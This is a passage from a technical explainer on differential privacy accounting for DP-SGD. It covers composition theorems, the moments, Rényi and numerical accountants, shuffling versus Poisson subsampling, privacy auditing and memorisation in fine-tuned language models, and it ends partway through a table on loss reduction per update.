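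A reader can work out the whole curve from one (ε, δ) pair only if they also know that the noise is Gaussian, because the pair then determines σ, and σ determines the curve. Without that knowledge, the pair allows for much stronger attacks. For example, ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantee only that an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate detects the record at most 98.8% of the time, whereas the true limit for Gaussian noise is 26%. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) points out that two procedures can match at the (ε, δ) pair chosen for comparison and differ elsewhere.

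Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting μ, which doesn't depend on a choice of δ. A reader used to ε still needs a way to interpret it. Kulynych and Honkela compared attack success under Gaussian noise with attack success under guarantees where δ = 0. They suggest μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious conversion, or ε/3 if very unlikely events don't matter. A single step at σ = 1 is then comparable to a guarantee of ε = 5 with δ = 0 by the cautious conversion, or ε = 3 by the less cautious one.

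## How epsilon grows over many steps

A training run takes thousands of noisy steps, and each one gives an attacker another chance to learn about any one record. The privacy losses accumulate across steps, which is called composition, and this raises ε. Subsampling reduces the privacy loss per step because each record is left out of most batches.

The main example here, from Abadi and colleagues, uses q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 epochs. An epoch is 1/q = 100 steps, which process n records on average, so the run has T = 10,000 steps.

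### Composition without sampling

The simplest way to combine privacy guarantees is to add their parameters. If one procedure is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, running both on the same data is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021, *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*). This holds even if the second procedure uses the output of the first. DP-SGD needs this because each step computes gradients at the weights produced by earlier steps.

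Adding is safe but very pessimistic, since it assumes a near-worst draw of noise at every step. In fact the privacy loss L varies from step to step, and some draws point away from the record even when it is present. If every step uses the whole dataset, L has mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Over T steps with fresh noise, the total has mean T/(2σ²) and standard deviation √T/σ. A single step with noise multiplier σ/√T has exactly the same privacy loss, so T full-batch steps are μ-Gaussian differentially private with

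μ = √T / σ

For example, 100 full-batch steps at σ = 10 have the same total privacy loss as one step at σ = 1, so ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding up the 100 separate guarantees, each at δ = 10⁻⁷, would give ε ≈ 45 for the same total δ.

### Amplification by subsampling

Suppose one step satisfies (ε₀, δ₀)-differential privacy for the records in its batch. A record in the dataset enters the batch with probability q, and otherwise the step runs exactly as if the record did not exist. Let p be the probability of some set of outcomes without the record. With the record in the dataset, that probability is at most

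(1 − q)·p + q·(e^ε₀·p + δ₀)

The sampled step therefore satisfies the guarantee with

ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ = q·δ₀

The same bound holds when the two datasets trade places. At q = 0.01, it gives these values for one step:

| σ | ε₀ with the full batch, δ₀ = 10⁻⁵ | ε with sampling, δ = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

Sampling divides ε by about 60 at σ = 4, but by less than 2 at σ = 0.5. When ε₀ is large, the formula is close to ε₀ − ln(1/q), so sampling at 1% subtracts at most 4.6. Weak noise leaves a record exposed whenever it enters a batch, and sampling only makes the record enter batches less often.

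Amplification works only if the attacker never learns which records were in which batch. The formula also assumes Poisson subsampling, so shuffled batches need a separate analysis.

### Combining the two with general-purpose rules

For the 10,000-step example, adding up the amplified guarantees gives ε ≈ 220, which is useless. The strong composition theorem, also known as advanced composition, uses the partial cancellation between steps. As Gopi and colleagues state it, k runs of an (ε, δ) procedure together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′) with

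ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term grows only as √k, and it dominates when ε is small.

Abadi and colleagues report that strong composition gives ε = 9.34 for the example after 100 epochs and 24.22 after 400. Both figures closely match a calculation that sets each step's ε to q times the value from the classical rule. That shortcut is accurate only when ε₀ is small, and here ε₀ is above 1. With the amplification formula above and the exact ε₀, strong composition gives about 17 after 100 epochs, so the published comparison makes strong composition look better than it is.

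The theorem is loose because it uses only one (ε, δ) pair from each step's curve and ignores the rest.

### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant follows the distribution of the privacy loss more closely. It has three stages.

It starts with the distribution of one step. As before, the attacker's problem reduces to one number, y. Let p₀ be the density of N(0, σ²) and p₁ the density of N(1, σ²). Without the record, y has density p₀. With the record in the dataset, y has the density of a mixture of two Gaussians:

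p = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁

The privacy loss of one step is then

L(y) = ln(p/p₀) = ln(1 − q + q·e^((y − ½)/σ²))

At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, the privacy loss L from one step can't fall below ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01, but it has no upper limit. Most steps reveal almost nothing about whether a particular example was in the training data, though a few can reveal a lot.

The accountant then computes the log moments of L,

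K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)]

for a range of positive values of λ. A larger λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. Abadi and colleagues integrate numerically, and found that λ up to 32 was enough for their purposes. They compute the moment in both directions, with the record added and with it removed, and keep the larger.

Log moments are useful because they add across steps. Each step draws a fresh batch and fresh noise, so the expected value of e^(λ(L₁ + … + L_T)) is a product of T factors, and its logarithm is T·K(λ). Abadi and colleagues prove that this sum is still a valid bound when each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

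The last stage converts the total into (ε, δ). By Markov's inequality, the total loss exceeds ε with probability at most e^(T·K(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

ε = (T·K(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

Every λ gives a valid ε, so the accountant reports the smallest. In the example, ln(1/δ) = 11.5, and the calculation looks like this:

| λ | T·K(λ) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 1.73 |
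| 19 | 12.4 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 34.8 | 1.45 |

The best choice is λ = 19, which gives the ε = 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues report. After 400 epochs they get ε = 2.55, about a tenth of the value that strong composition gives.

### Rényi and numerical accountants

In 2017, Mironov turned this way of tracking privacy loss into a privacy definition called Rényi differential privacy. K(λ)/λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. An analyst can bound this divergence for any mechanism, then add the bounds across different mechanisms. The computing time doesn't depend on the number of steps.

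The result is still only an upper bound on ε, because Markov's inequality is loose and the conversion, like probabilistic differential privacy, uses a stricter condition than the usual definition requires. Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Connect the Dots* that the method also fails for mechanisms whose log moments are infinite.

Numerical accountants avoid both sources of slack by computing the distribution of the total loss itself. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, and the fast Fourier transform computes convolutions quickly. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) applied this idea to the privacy loss. From the distribution of the total loss, the accountant reads off

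δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L_total))]

which is the exact definition, with no inequality in between.

A computer has to round the privacy loss to values on a grid, and the rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution so that its mean matches the true one. The errors then partly cancel, and the total error grows as √T instead of T. This permits a much coarser grid, so the running time for T identical steps grows roughly as √T, compared with T^1.5 for the best earlier method. Their accountant returns an upper and a lower bound on ε. In a test with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the two bounds almost coincided, while the Rényi accountant gave a much larger ε.

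Doroshenko and colleagues improved the rounding. The smallest valid δ is a convex function of e^ε, so straight lines between points on its curve never fall below the curve. Their method computes the curve exactly at the grid points and connects them with straight lines. This overestimates δ slightly, and they prove that no other safe estimate on the same grid does better. On a test with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, their method matched the accuracy of the one then in Google's library while using a grid about 67 times coarser and running about 300 times faster.

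In the main example, a numerical calculation lowers ε from 1.26 to 0.95 for the same training run. A trainer content with ε = 1.26 could instead reduce σ from 4 to about 3.1. Gomez and colleagues argue that one can treat the output of these accountants as exact up to floating-point precision, because attacks on worst-case datasets come close to matching it.

### The square-root rule

The moments accountant also yields a simple formula for how much noise a run needs. When σ is at least 1 and q is small, Abadi and colleagues bound the total log moment by roughly T·q²λ²/σ². Putting this into the conversion gives

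ε = T·q²λ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/λ

The two terms pull in opposite directions, and the sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for σ at that point gives

σ ≈ c · q·√(T·ln(1/δ)) / ε

with c = 2 for this simplified bound. Abadi and colleagues' theorem has the same form but leaves the constant unspecified.

With ε, δ and q fixed, the noise must therefore grow as √T, so quadrupling the steps requires doubling the noise. If σ stays fixed, quadrupling the steps doubles ε, which fits the rise from 1.26 to 2.55. Gopi and colleagues use the same relation to explain that accurate accounting matters because lowering a computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs.

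When the number of steps T is fixed, the required σ is proportional to the sampling rate q. When the number of epochs E is fixed, T = E/q and the rule contains √(qE), so doubling the batch size requires only about 1.4 times the noise. Changing δ has little effect, since going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ also multiplies σ by about 1.4.

The theorem covers only values of ε below some constant times q²T, and its proof requires σ ≥ 1 and q < 1/(16σ). These are limits of the proof, so the rule may hold somewhat beyond them. In the main example q²T = 1, but a run of 100 steps at the same q has q²T = 0.01, so the theorem covers only very small values of ε for that run.

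### Where halving the noise costs much more than double

A formula from Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, makes it easier to see what happens when σ is small. The total privacy loss is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes approximately Gaussian. A Gaussian loss of this kind is the same as that of a single full-batch step. As T grows with q√T held constant, the run approaches μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

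μ = q·√( T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

The factor e^(1/σ²) − 1 is the variance of the likelihood ratio p₁/p₀ when the record is absent. It measures how much an attacker could learn from a step that included the record. Sampling multiplies this variance by q², and the contributions from the T steps add up.

For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the formula reduces to μ ≈ q√T/σ. This is q times the full-batch result √T/σ, and it agrees with the square-root rule. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, the formula before this approximation gives μ = 0.254, so the whole run leaks about as much as one full-batch step at σ = 3.9.

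When σ is small, the exponential term dominates. In the table, only σ varies, while q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵ stay fixed. Each ε comes from the exact single-step formula with 1/μ in place of σ.

| σ | μ | ε from the limit formula | ε from log moments | ε computed numerically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.14 | 2.7 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
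| 0.5 | 7.3 | 57 | 49 | 43 |

The last column uses the saddle-point method, one of the numerical approaches that *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) surveys. The method reweights the privacy loss distribution towards its tail before applying a Gaussian approximation, so the approximation is accurate in the tail, which determines δ.

Halving σ from 4 to 2 multiplies μ by 2.1 and ε by 2.3. Halving σ again, to 1, multiplies ε by 2.9. Reducing it from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by 5.6 and ε by 7, which takes the run from weak protection to almost none. The square-root rule does not hold across this whole range, because c is not constant. Calculated from the numerical values of ε, c is 1.1, 1.3, 1.8 and 6.4 for σ = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

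The table for a single step shows the same effect. When σ is above 1, a record that enters a batch is still fairly well hidden, and sampling reduces the leak by a large factor. Most of that reduction disappears when σ falls below 1.

The shape of the curve also changes what a longer run requires. *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization* solves the limit formula for σ:

σ = 1 / √( ln(1 + μ²/(q²T)) )

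At q = 0.01 and μ = 1, this gives σ = 0.65 for 1,000 steps, 1.2 for 10,000, 3.2 for 100,000 and 10 for a million. The last tenfold increase in T multiplies σ by 3.1, close to √10. The first multiplies it by only 1.9, because even a short run needs a σ of this order to hide a record that appears in a batch, which is more noise than the square-root rule suggests.

### How far to trust the limit formula

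The limit formula is easy to use but is an approximation and doesn't guarantee anything for a run of finite length. It slightly understates ε in the first three rows of the table, so a trainer who reported those values would claim a little more privacy than the run provides.

The error can be much larger in short runs with a low sampling rate. For a single step with the settings from Gopi and colleagues' test (q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷), the subsampling formula, which is exact for one step, gives ε ≈ 0.13. The limit formula gives 0.007, about 20 times too low. The privacy loss in this step is far from Gaussian because the record is in the batch only once in 1,000 times, and nearly all of the risk comes from that case. More steps bring the total closer to Gaussian, but Gopi and colleagues still found that the limit formula significantly underreported ε for full training runs at these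 settings.

A Gaussian approximation of this type can still underestimate the privacy loss at a higher sampling rate, as *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also found in simulations of DP-SGD at q = 0.1. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) warns that the limiting μ can likewise be too optimistic for any finite run when batches are formed in a different way.

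At σ = 0.5 the formula instead overestimates epsilon, giving 57 when the numerical value is 43. It implies an average total privacy loss of μ²/2 ≈ 27, but the true average is about 13. This happens because the formula uses the variance of the likelihood ratio, which a few enormous values dominate. The privacy loss is the logarithm of that ratio, so it grows far more slowly.

Bu and colleagues saw the limit formula's low ε values as an advantage. For a digit-recognition model trained for 45 epochs at σ = 0.7, the formula gave ε = 5.07, while the moments accountant gave 7.10. They proposed using the difference to train with less noise. In the main example, at σ = 4, the limit formula gives 0.94, the numerical accountant 0.95 and the moments accountant 1.26, so nearly all of the gap comes from the moments accountant's overestimate. But confirming this requires running a numerical accountant,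 which provides the guarantee without the limit formula.

A single μ can still summarise a run, though not always exactly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) proves that the trade-off curve of a sampled Gaussian step need not match the curve for any μ. Gomez and colleagues compute the curve with a numerical accountant and find the smallest μ whose guarantee holds everywhere along it. For an image classifier trained with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and 2,000 steps, the resulting bound was almost indistinguishable from the exact curve. On the exact curve, an attacker with a 10% false-positive rate detects a record at most 61% of the time.

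## When the reported epsilon is too low or too high

A numerical accountant computes ε almost exactly, but it assumes that the code uses Poisson subsampling, that the attacker sees every noisy gradient sum and knows all the other records, and that the target's gradient reaches the clipping norm at every step. Most training code doesn't use Poisson subsampling, so the reported ε is often too low. Real attackers usually see much less, and many records have smaller gradients, so ε can also be far higher than the actual leakage.

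### Shuffled batches with a Poisson epsilon

Practitioners usually shuffle the data because Poisson batches vary in size, which is awkward for the software, and because picking records at random is slow when the data don't fit in memory. They then report the ε that an accountant computes for Poisson subsampling. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how large the error can be. These are their results for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶:

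| σ | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, going through the data in a fixed order that the attacker knows gives an ε of about 11.0, so shuffling adds almost no protection.

The proof uses a dataset that makes the attack easy. The target's clipped gradient is +1 and every other record's is −1, in units of C along one direction. Each shuffled batch holds exactly b records, so a batch without the target sums to −b, while the target's batch sums to −b + 2. To keep batch sizes equal, the comparison dataset replaces the target with a blank record that contributes nothing, so that batch sums to −b + 1. In both datasets, one batch's sum differs from the rest, and the attacker only has to distinguish a difference of 2 from a difference of 1. Under Poisson subsampling, the other records enter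 batches independently of the target, so they don't help the attacker find the target's batch.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* also gives results for σ = 0.4 and 10,000 steps. Suppose the attacker reports the target as present whenever some batch sum is more than 2.14 above −b. This happens about 36% of the time when the target is present and 0.26% of the time when it is absent. At ε = 4, the definition of differential privacy requires δ to be at least 0.36 − e⁴ × 0.0026 ≈ 0.22. The best threshold raises this lower bound to 0.226, and knowing the target's batch in advance would raise it to 0.244. With Poisson subsampling, δ stays below 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

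These are lower bounds, and nobody has a tight upper bound for shuffling. The epsilon for a fixed order is a safe upper bound, because shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. With a fixed order, each record appears once per epoch, so E epochs leak as much as one full-batch step with noise multiplier σ/√E. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses this upper bound and extends the lower bounds to several epochs.

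In the 100-epoch example with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the upper bound is the ε of a single step at σ = 0.4, about 13.2. If the code shuffles once and repeats the same order every epoch, the lower bound is also about 13.2. The accountant's value for Poisson subsampling is 0.95. If the code reshuffles before each epoch, the worst-case ε is below 13.2, but the lower bounds in *Scalable DP-SGD* show that reshuffling can still require much more noise than Poisson subsampling for the same ε.

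When ε is large, accounting that assumes Poisson subsampling reports too high an ε for training that shuffles the data or reads it in a fixed order. Under Poisson subsampling, a record may enter several batches by chance, and this rare case makes it less private than even a fixed order when ε is large.

*Scalable DP-SGD* also tests how correct accounting affects accuracy, using models that predict clicks on online ads and a dataset of about 46 million examples. At the same σ, shuffling and Poisson subsampling gave similar accuracy. When each method used the σ that its own analysis required, shuffling did worse at small ε, even though the calculation used the most favorable σ for shuffling, and slightly better at large ε.

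A trainer can therefore switch to Poisson subsampling without losing much accuracy, and the difficulty is mostly in implementing it. The paper's version sets a maximum batch size, pads smaller batches with zero-weight records and drops records from the rare batches that are too large. This adds a negligible amount to δ. The method does not help people whose data loaders shuffle only within a limited buffer, which neither analysis covers.

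### Samplers that fix how often a record appears

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small change to shuffling: assign each record to one of the T batches at random, independently of the other records. Every record still appears exactly once per pass, but the batch sizes now vary, so the other records no longer reveal the target's position. Existing code can produce these batches by shuffling the data and then splitting it into batches of randomly drawn sizes instead of equal ones.

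This method is at least as private as shuffling, and it is more private than Poisson subsampling once ε is large enough. In the practical settings the paper tested, its privacy was similar to Poisson's or better. On two advertising datasets, all three samplers gave similar accuracy at σ between 0.1 and 0.4. Ordinary accountants don't work for this method because a record that appears in one batch can't appear in the others, so the paper estimates δ by simulating many noise draws.

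Random allocation extends the idea to longer runs by placing each record in exactly k of the T steps, chosen uniformly at random. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) credits the scheme to Feldman and Shenfeld. It is less random than Poisson subsampling, so one might expect weaker privacy.

*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) shows why less random sampling can lower ε. When σ is small, a record that enters m batches has a privacy loss of about m/(2σ²). Under Poisson subsampling with an average of 10 appearances, roughly 0.3% of records appear 20 times or more. That probability is far larger than a δ of 10⁻⁵, so ε has to cover these records too. Fixing the number of times each record appears removes this variation.

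Dong and Özgür prove that, among schemes that choose each record's batches independently of the other records, random allocation is the best in the limits of very small and very large σ. Across more than 60 realistic configurations, it needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson subsampling at low noise levels and about the same amount at high ones. The gain is modest, and accounting for random allocation takes more computation. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) aims to reduce that computation.

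### A lower limit on the noise multiplier

How small can σ be before worst-case privacy becomes impossible? In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk answer this for one shuffled epoch of M updates. Either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or some attack has a detection rate that exceeds its false-positive rate by at least

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

| M | Threshold for σ | Attacker's minimum advantage below it |
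|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 43 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 45 percentage points |

In the attack behind the theorem, the attacker gets one number from each update and divides it by σ. The result is standard Gaussian noise, plus 1/σ if the batch contains the target. The largest of M standard Gaussian draws averages at most √(2 ln M). When σ is below the threshold, 1/σ exceeds this bound, so the target's batch tends to stand out. If the attacker reports the target whenever the largest result exceeds 1/σ, they detect a target that is in the data at least half the time. With M = 100 and σ at the threshold, the false-positive rate is about 11%.

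The same threshold holds for Poisson subsampling, but the guaranteed advantage falls to 27 and 29 percentage points because a record has about a 37% chance of missing every batch. Balls-and-bins sampling has the same limit as shuffling.

A σ above the threshold is necessary for strong privacy but far from sufficient. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, a batch size of 128 gives M = 390 and a threshold of 0.29. At that σ, ε is at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25. A single-digit ε with shuffled batches at these settings therefore requires more noise than the theorem's minimum.

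Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with σ at the threshold. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs with shuffling:

| Batch size | σ | Without noise or clipping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

A transformer with 136 million parameters that sorted news articles by topic fell from 91.4% to 82.6% at batch size 128.

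In Ertan and van Dijk's experiments, much of the accuracy loss comes from combining this noise with small batches. As the batch grows, the ratio of noise to batch size falls from 0.0023 to 0.0001, and the loss shrinks from 39 points to 6. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the noise limits accuracy however long the model trains. They also kept optimiser settings tuned for training without noise, because they were not aiming for the best private accuracy.

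The paper cautions that the limit comes from assuming a worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update, and isn't inherent to DP-SGD. Such access is realistic in federated learning, where many devices send their updates to a central server, but much less so when a company trains a model in private and releases only the result.

### Attackers who see only the final model

A hidden-state analysis computes ε for an attacker who sees the final weights but none of the earlier ones. Any reduction in ε depends on whether training gradually erases the effect of early steps.

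Suppose every step uses the whole dataset, each record's gradient stays the same throughout, and weight decay shrinks the weights by 1% before each update. A record's contribution from k steps ago has then shrunk by a factor of 0.99ᵏ, and so has the noise from that step. Over a long run, the record's contributions add up to 100 times that of a single step. The noise adds up to only 7.1 times that of a single step, because independent draws partly cancel. The final weights therefore satisfy μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

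μ = 14.1 / σ

however long training lasts. An attacker who sees every step gets μ = √T/σ, which keeps growing. With σ = 100 and 10,000 steps, that attacker has μ = 1, or ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker who sees only the final weights has μ = 0.14, or ε ≈ 0.5.

Without weight decay, early updates in this example stay in the weights at full size. After T steps, the record's contributions add up to T and the noise has standard deviation σ√T, so the final weights leak as much about the record as the whole sequence of updates.

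Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a more general result of this kind. For smooth, convex loss functions and weights confined to a bounded region, the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirical Privacy Variance* that hidden-state analyses typically need assumptions like these, and that many also modify DP-SGD.

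Neural networks don't have convex losses. *Scalable DP-SGD* cites a 2024 proof by Annamalai that, without further assumptions on the loss, keeping the intermediate weights secret doesn't guarantee a smaller ε. Annamalai constructed a loss function for which the final weights reveal as much as all the intermediate ones together. An ordinary network may well leak less, but a trainer can't report a smaller ε just because the intermediate weights were kept secret.

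### Records with small or common gradients

The reported ε applies to every record, so it must be large enough for the most exposed one. In the 10,000-step example at σ = 1, this worst-case ε is 6.2. Halving a record's gradient norm protects it as much as doubling σ, so a record whose gradient norm never exceeds half the clipping norm has its own ε of about 2.2. If the gradient norm stays below a quarter of the clipping norm, the record's ε is about 0.95.

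These per-record values help explain why many records are safer than the reported ε implies, but they are hard to use as guarantees. A record's gradient depends on the weights, which differ between runs. The values also depend on private data, so publishing them could leak information.

Records that resemble many others may have further protection. The worst-case attacker knows which other records were in each batch and subtracts their gradients from the sum. Suppose an attacker doesn't know this, and 1,000 other records have almost the same gradient as the target. At q = 0.01, an average of 10 of them enter each batch, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. If their gradients have length C, the sum varies by about 3C between steps before DP-SGD adds any noise. At σ = 0.5, this variation hides the target much better than the Gaussian noise does.

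*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally analyzes this idea and finds that DP-SGD leaks much less about many records in common benchmark datasets than the worst-case ε allows. An unusual record, such as that of a patient with a rare disease, may not get this extra protection.

### Estimating epsilon by attacking the model

A privacy audit attacks a training procedure and works out the smallest ε that is consistent with the attack's success. It gives a lower bound on ε, while an accountant gives an upper bound. If we ignore δ, the detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, so

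ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false-positive rate)

This formula can give a low ε even with the best possible attack. For one noisy step at σ = 1, the best attack detects the record 26% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, which only shows that ε is at least 1.65. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it detects the record 1.8% of the time, and the bound rises to 2.9. The exact value is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. To get close to it, the auditor would have to measure a false-positive rate so low that it would take tens of thousands of trials. A low audited ε therefore doesn't prove that the model is private, because the attack may have been weak or the trials too few.

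*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of trials by using the known shape of the trade-off curve for Gaussian noise. On that curve, a detection rate of 26% at 5% false positives corresponds to μ = 1, and so to the full ε of 4.38. The audit needs only two training runs. When the attacker could see every update, the audited ε nearly matched the accountant's, even on ordinary datasets, so the accountant's ε is at most a slight overstatement for such an attacker.

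*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that trains the model only once. The auditor flips a coin for each of many test records to decide whether to include it in the training set, and after training, an attacker guesses which records were included. For an image classifier with a computed ε of 4, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 1.8 when the attacker saw all the intermediate weights and 1.3 when it saw only the final model. The gap between 1.3 and 4 could come from extra protection or from the limits of the attack.

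A later audit suggests that part of the gap comes from weak attacks. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) let the attacker choose the target's gradients. When every step included the target, hiding the intermediate weights gave no extra privacy. When only some steps included it, the audited ε matched the computed one only for a specially designed loss and large enough batches, so the computed ε may be too high in other cases.

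Audits can also show that a reported ε is too low. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) attacks models trained with shuffled batches, and *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* cites the measurements from those attacks as evidence that the gap between shuffling and Poisson subsampling also appears in practice.

### Memorisation at the same epsilon

People who contribute text to a language model may worry more about the model repeating their text than about an attacker detecting that it was in the training data.

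Carlini, Liu and colleagues ran an early test of this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added a sentence containing a random number to the training text of a small language model, then measured the number's exposure, which is high if the model assigns it a much higher probability than other numbers of the same form. Without privacy protection, the exposure was about 31 bits, and they could extract the number from the model. With DP-SGD, the exposure fell to about 3 bits or less, even at ε = 10⁹.

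An ε of 10⁹ guarantees nothing in practice, so the formal bound greatly overstated the leakage this test could detect. Clipping alone may explain much of the effect, since it limits how much one unusual sentence can change the weights. But the experiment used a small model and looked for a secret that appeared once. A different secret or a stronger attack could have given a different result.

Hu and colleagues studied how much memorisation can vary when ε stays the same. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,000 Enron emails, and two sizes of Llama 2 on invented author profiles. For each ε from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, and recalculated σ to keep ε and δ fixed. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in test loss, which excluded models that memorised little because they had barely learned.

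For the emails, the secrets were details such as phone numbers, and the main score measured how short a prompt could be and still make the model produce them. For the author profiles, the score was how often the model correctly named an author's genre.

At ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others had learned little about the authors. This variation grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

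Hu and colleagues used regression to estimate how each setting affected memorisation. A larger coefficient means that multiplying the setting by a given factor raises the score more. The two columns use different scores, so coefficients are comparable only within a column.

| Setting | GPT-2 small on emails, ε = 4 | Llama 2 7B on author profiles, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
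| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

The learning rate had the largest effect on memorisation, although ε doesn't depend on it. More steps also increased memorisation, even though keeping ε fixed over a longer run requires a larger σ. A larger σ therefore doesn't ensure less memorisation if the trainer also trains for longer.

According to the coefficients, doubling the batch size while halving the number of steps reduces memorisation, even though the model processes the same amount of data. Lowering the learning rate and training proportionally longer also reduces it. Trainers usually choose the settings that give the best test loss at a fixed ε, which tends to increase memorisation.

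These findings are consistent with the guarantee because ε is an upper limit, and two models can be at different distances below it. A secret may also appear in several records. In the dataset behind the ε = 8 result, Hu and colleagues had expanded the author profiles fourfold by paraphrasing them. If four records reveal the same genre, the guarantee for the genre is roughly four times weaker than for one record.

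Hu and colleagues also trained on shuffled batches but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson subsampling. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparison because they treated all the models alike. But the resulting error in ε depends on σ and the number of epochs, so models with the same reported ε may have had somewhat different true guarantees.

Hu and colleagues audited the models, using only the final weights, to see whether their true ε differed. The audited ε varied between models but had almost no correlation with memorisation (−0.13). It correlated much more strongly with test performance (0.71 in absolute value). The audit compared each model's loss on records inside and outside the training set, which may be a poor way to detect whether a model will repeat a phone number.

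For a single noisy step with a given sensitivity, a smaller ε always means more noise and less risk, but the relation between ε and memorisation in DP-SGD is not that simple. Even if a regulator tests a model at ε = 8 and finds that it doesn't repeat secrets, another model trained on the same data at the same or a lower ε could repeat them.

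## How noise reduces the progress of each update

The average update reduces the loss by less when σ is larger. Extra updates can make up for this, but as *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) points out, each one uses part of the privacy budget, the total ε that the trainer will accept.

In *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive a formula for how much one DP-SGD update lowers the population loss. The formula separates the reduction in progress caused by privacy noise from the reductions that also occur in ordinary SGD.

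### The expected fall in loss

The derivation approximates the loss near the current parameters by its slope and curvature. Let G be the gradient of the population loss, and let H be its Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes in each direction. If an update subtracts η·g from the parameters, then

fall in loss ≈ η·Gᵀg − (η²/2)·gᵀHg

The first part is the gain from moving downhill. The second is a correction for curvature, since the slope changes along the way.

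Bu and colleagues measure clipped gradients in units of the clipping norm, so that none is longer than 1:

g = (1/B) · ( Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ))/C + σ·z )

This is the usual DP-SGD update with the factor C moved into the learning rate. Clipping and dividing by C multiplies each record's gradient by a factor that depends on the gradient's length, and the derivation replaces these factors with their average, c. If no gradient is long enough to clip, c = 1/C. If clipping shortens every gradient, 1/c is a typical gradient length.

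With this approximation, g equals cG on average. Batch sampling adds a random error with covariance c²V/B, where V is the covariance of the individual records' gradients. Privacy noise adds a variance of σ²/B² in every direction. The expected fall in loss is then

ηc·‖G‖² − (η²/2) · ( c²·GᵀHG + c²·tr(HV)/B + σ²·tr(H)/B² )

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ηc·‖G‖² | Gain from moving along the gradient |
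| (η²/2)·c²·GᵀHG | Curvature cost of a step along the gradient |
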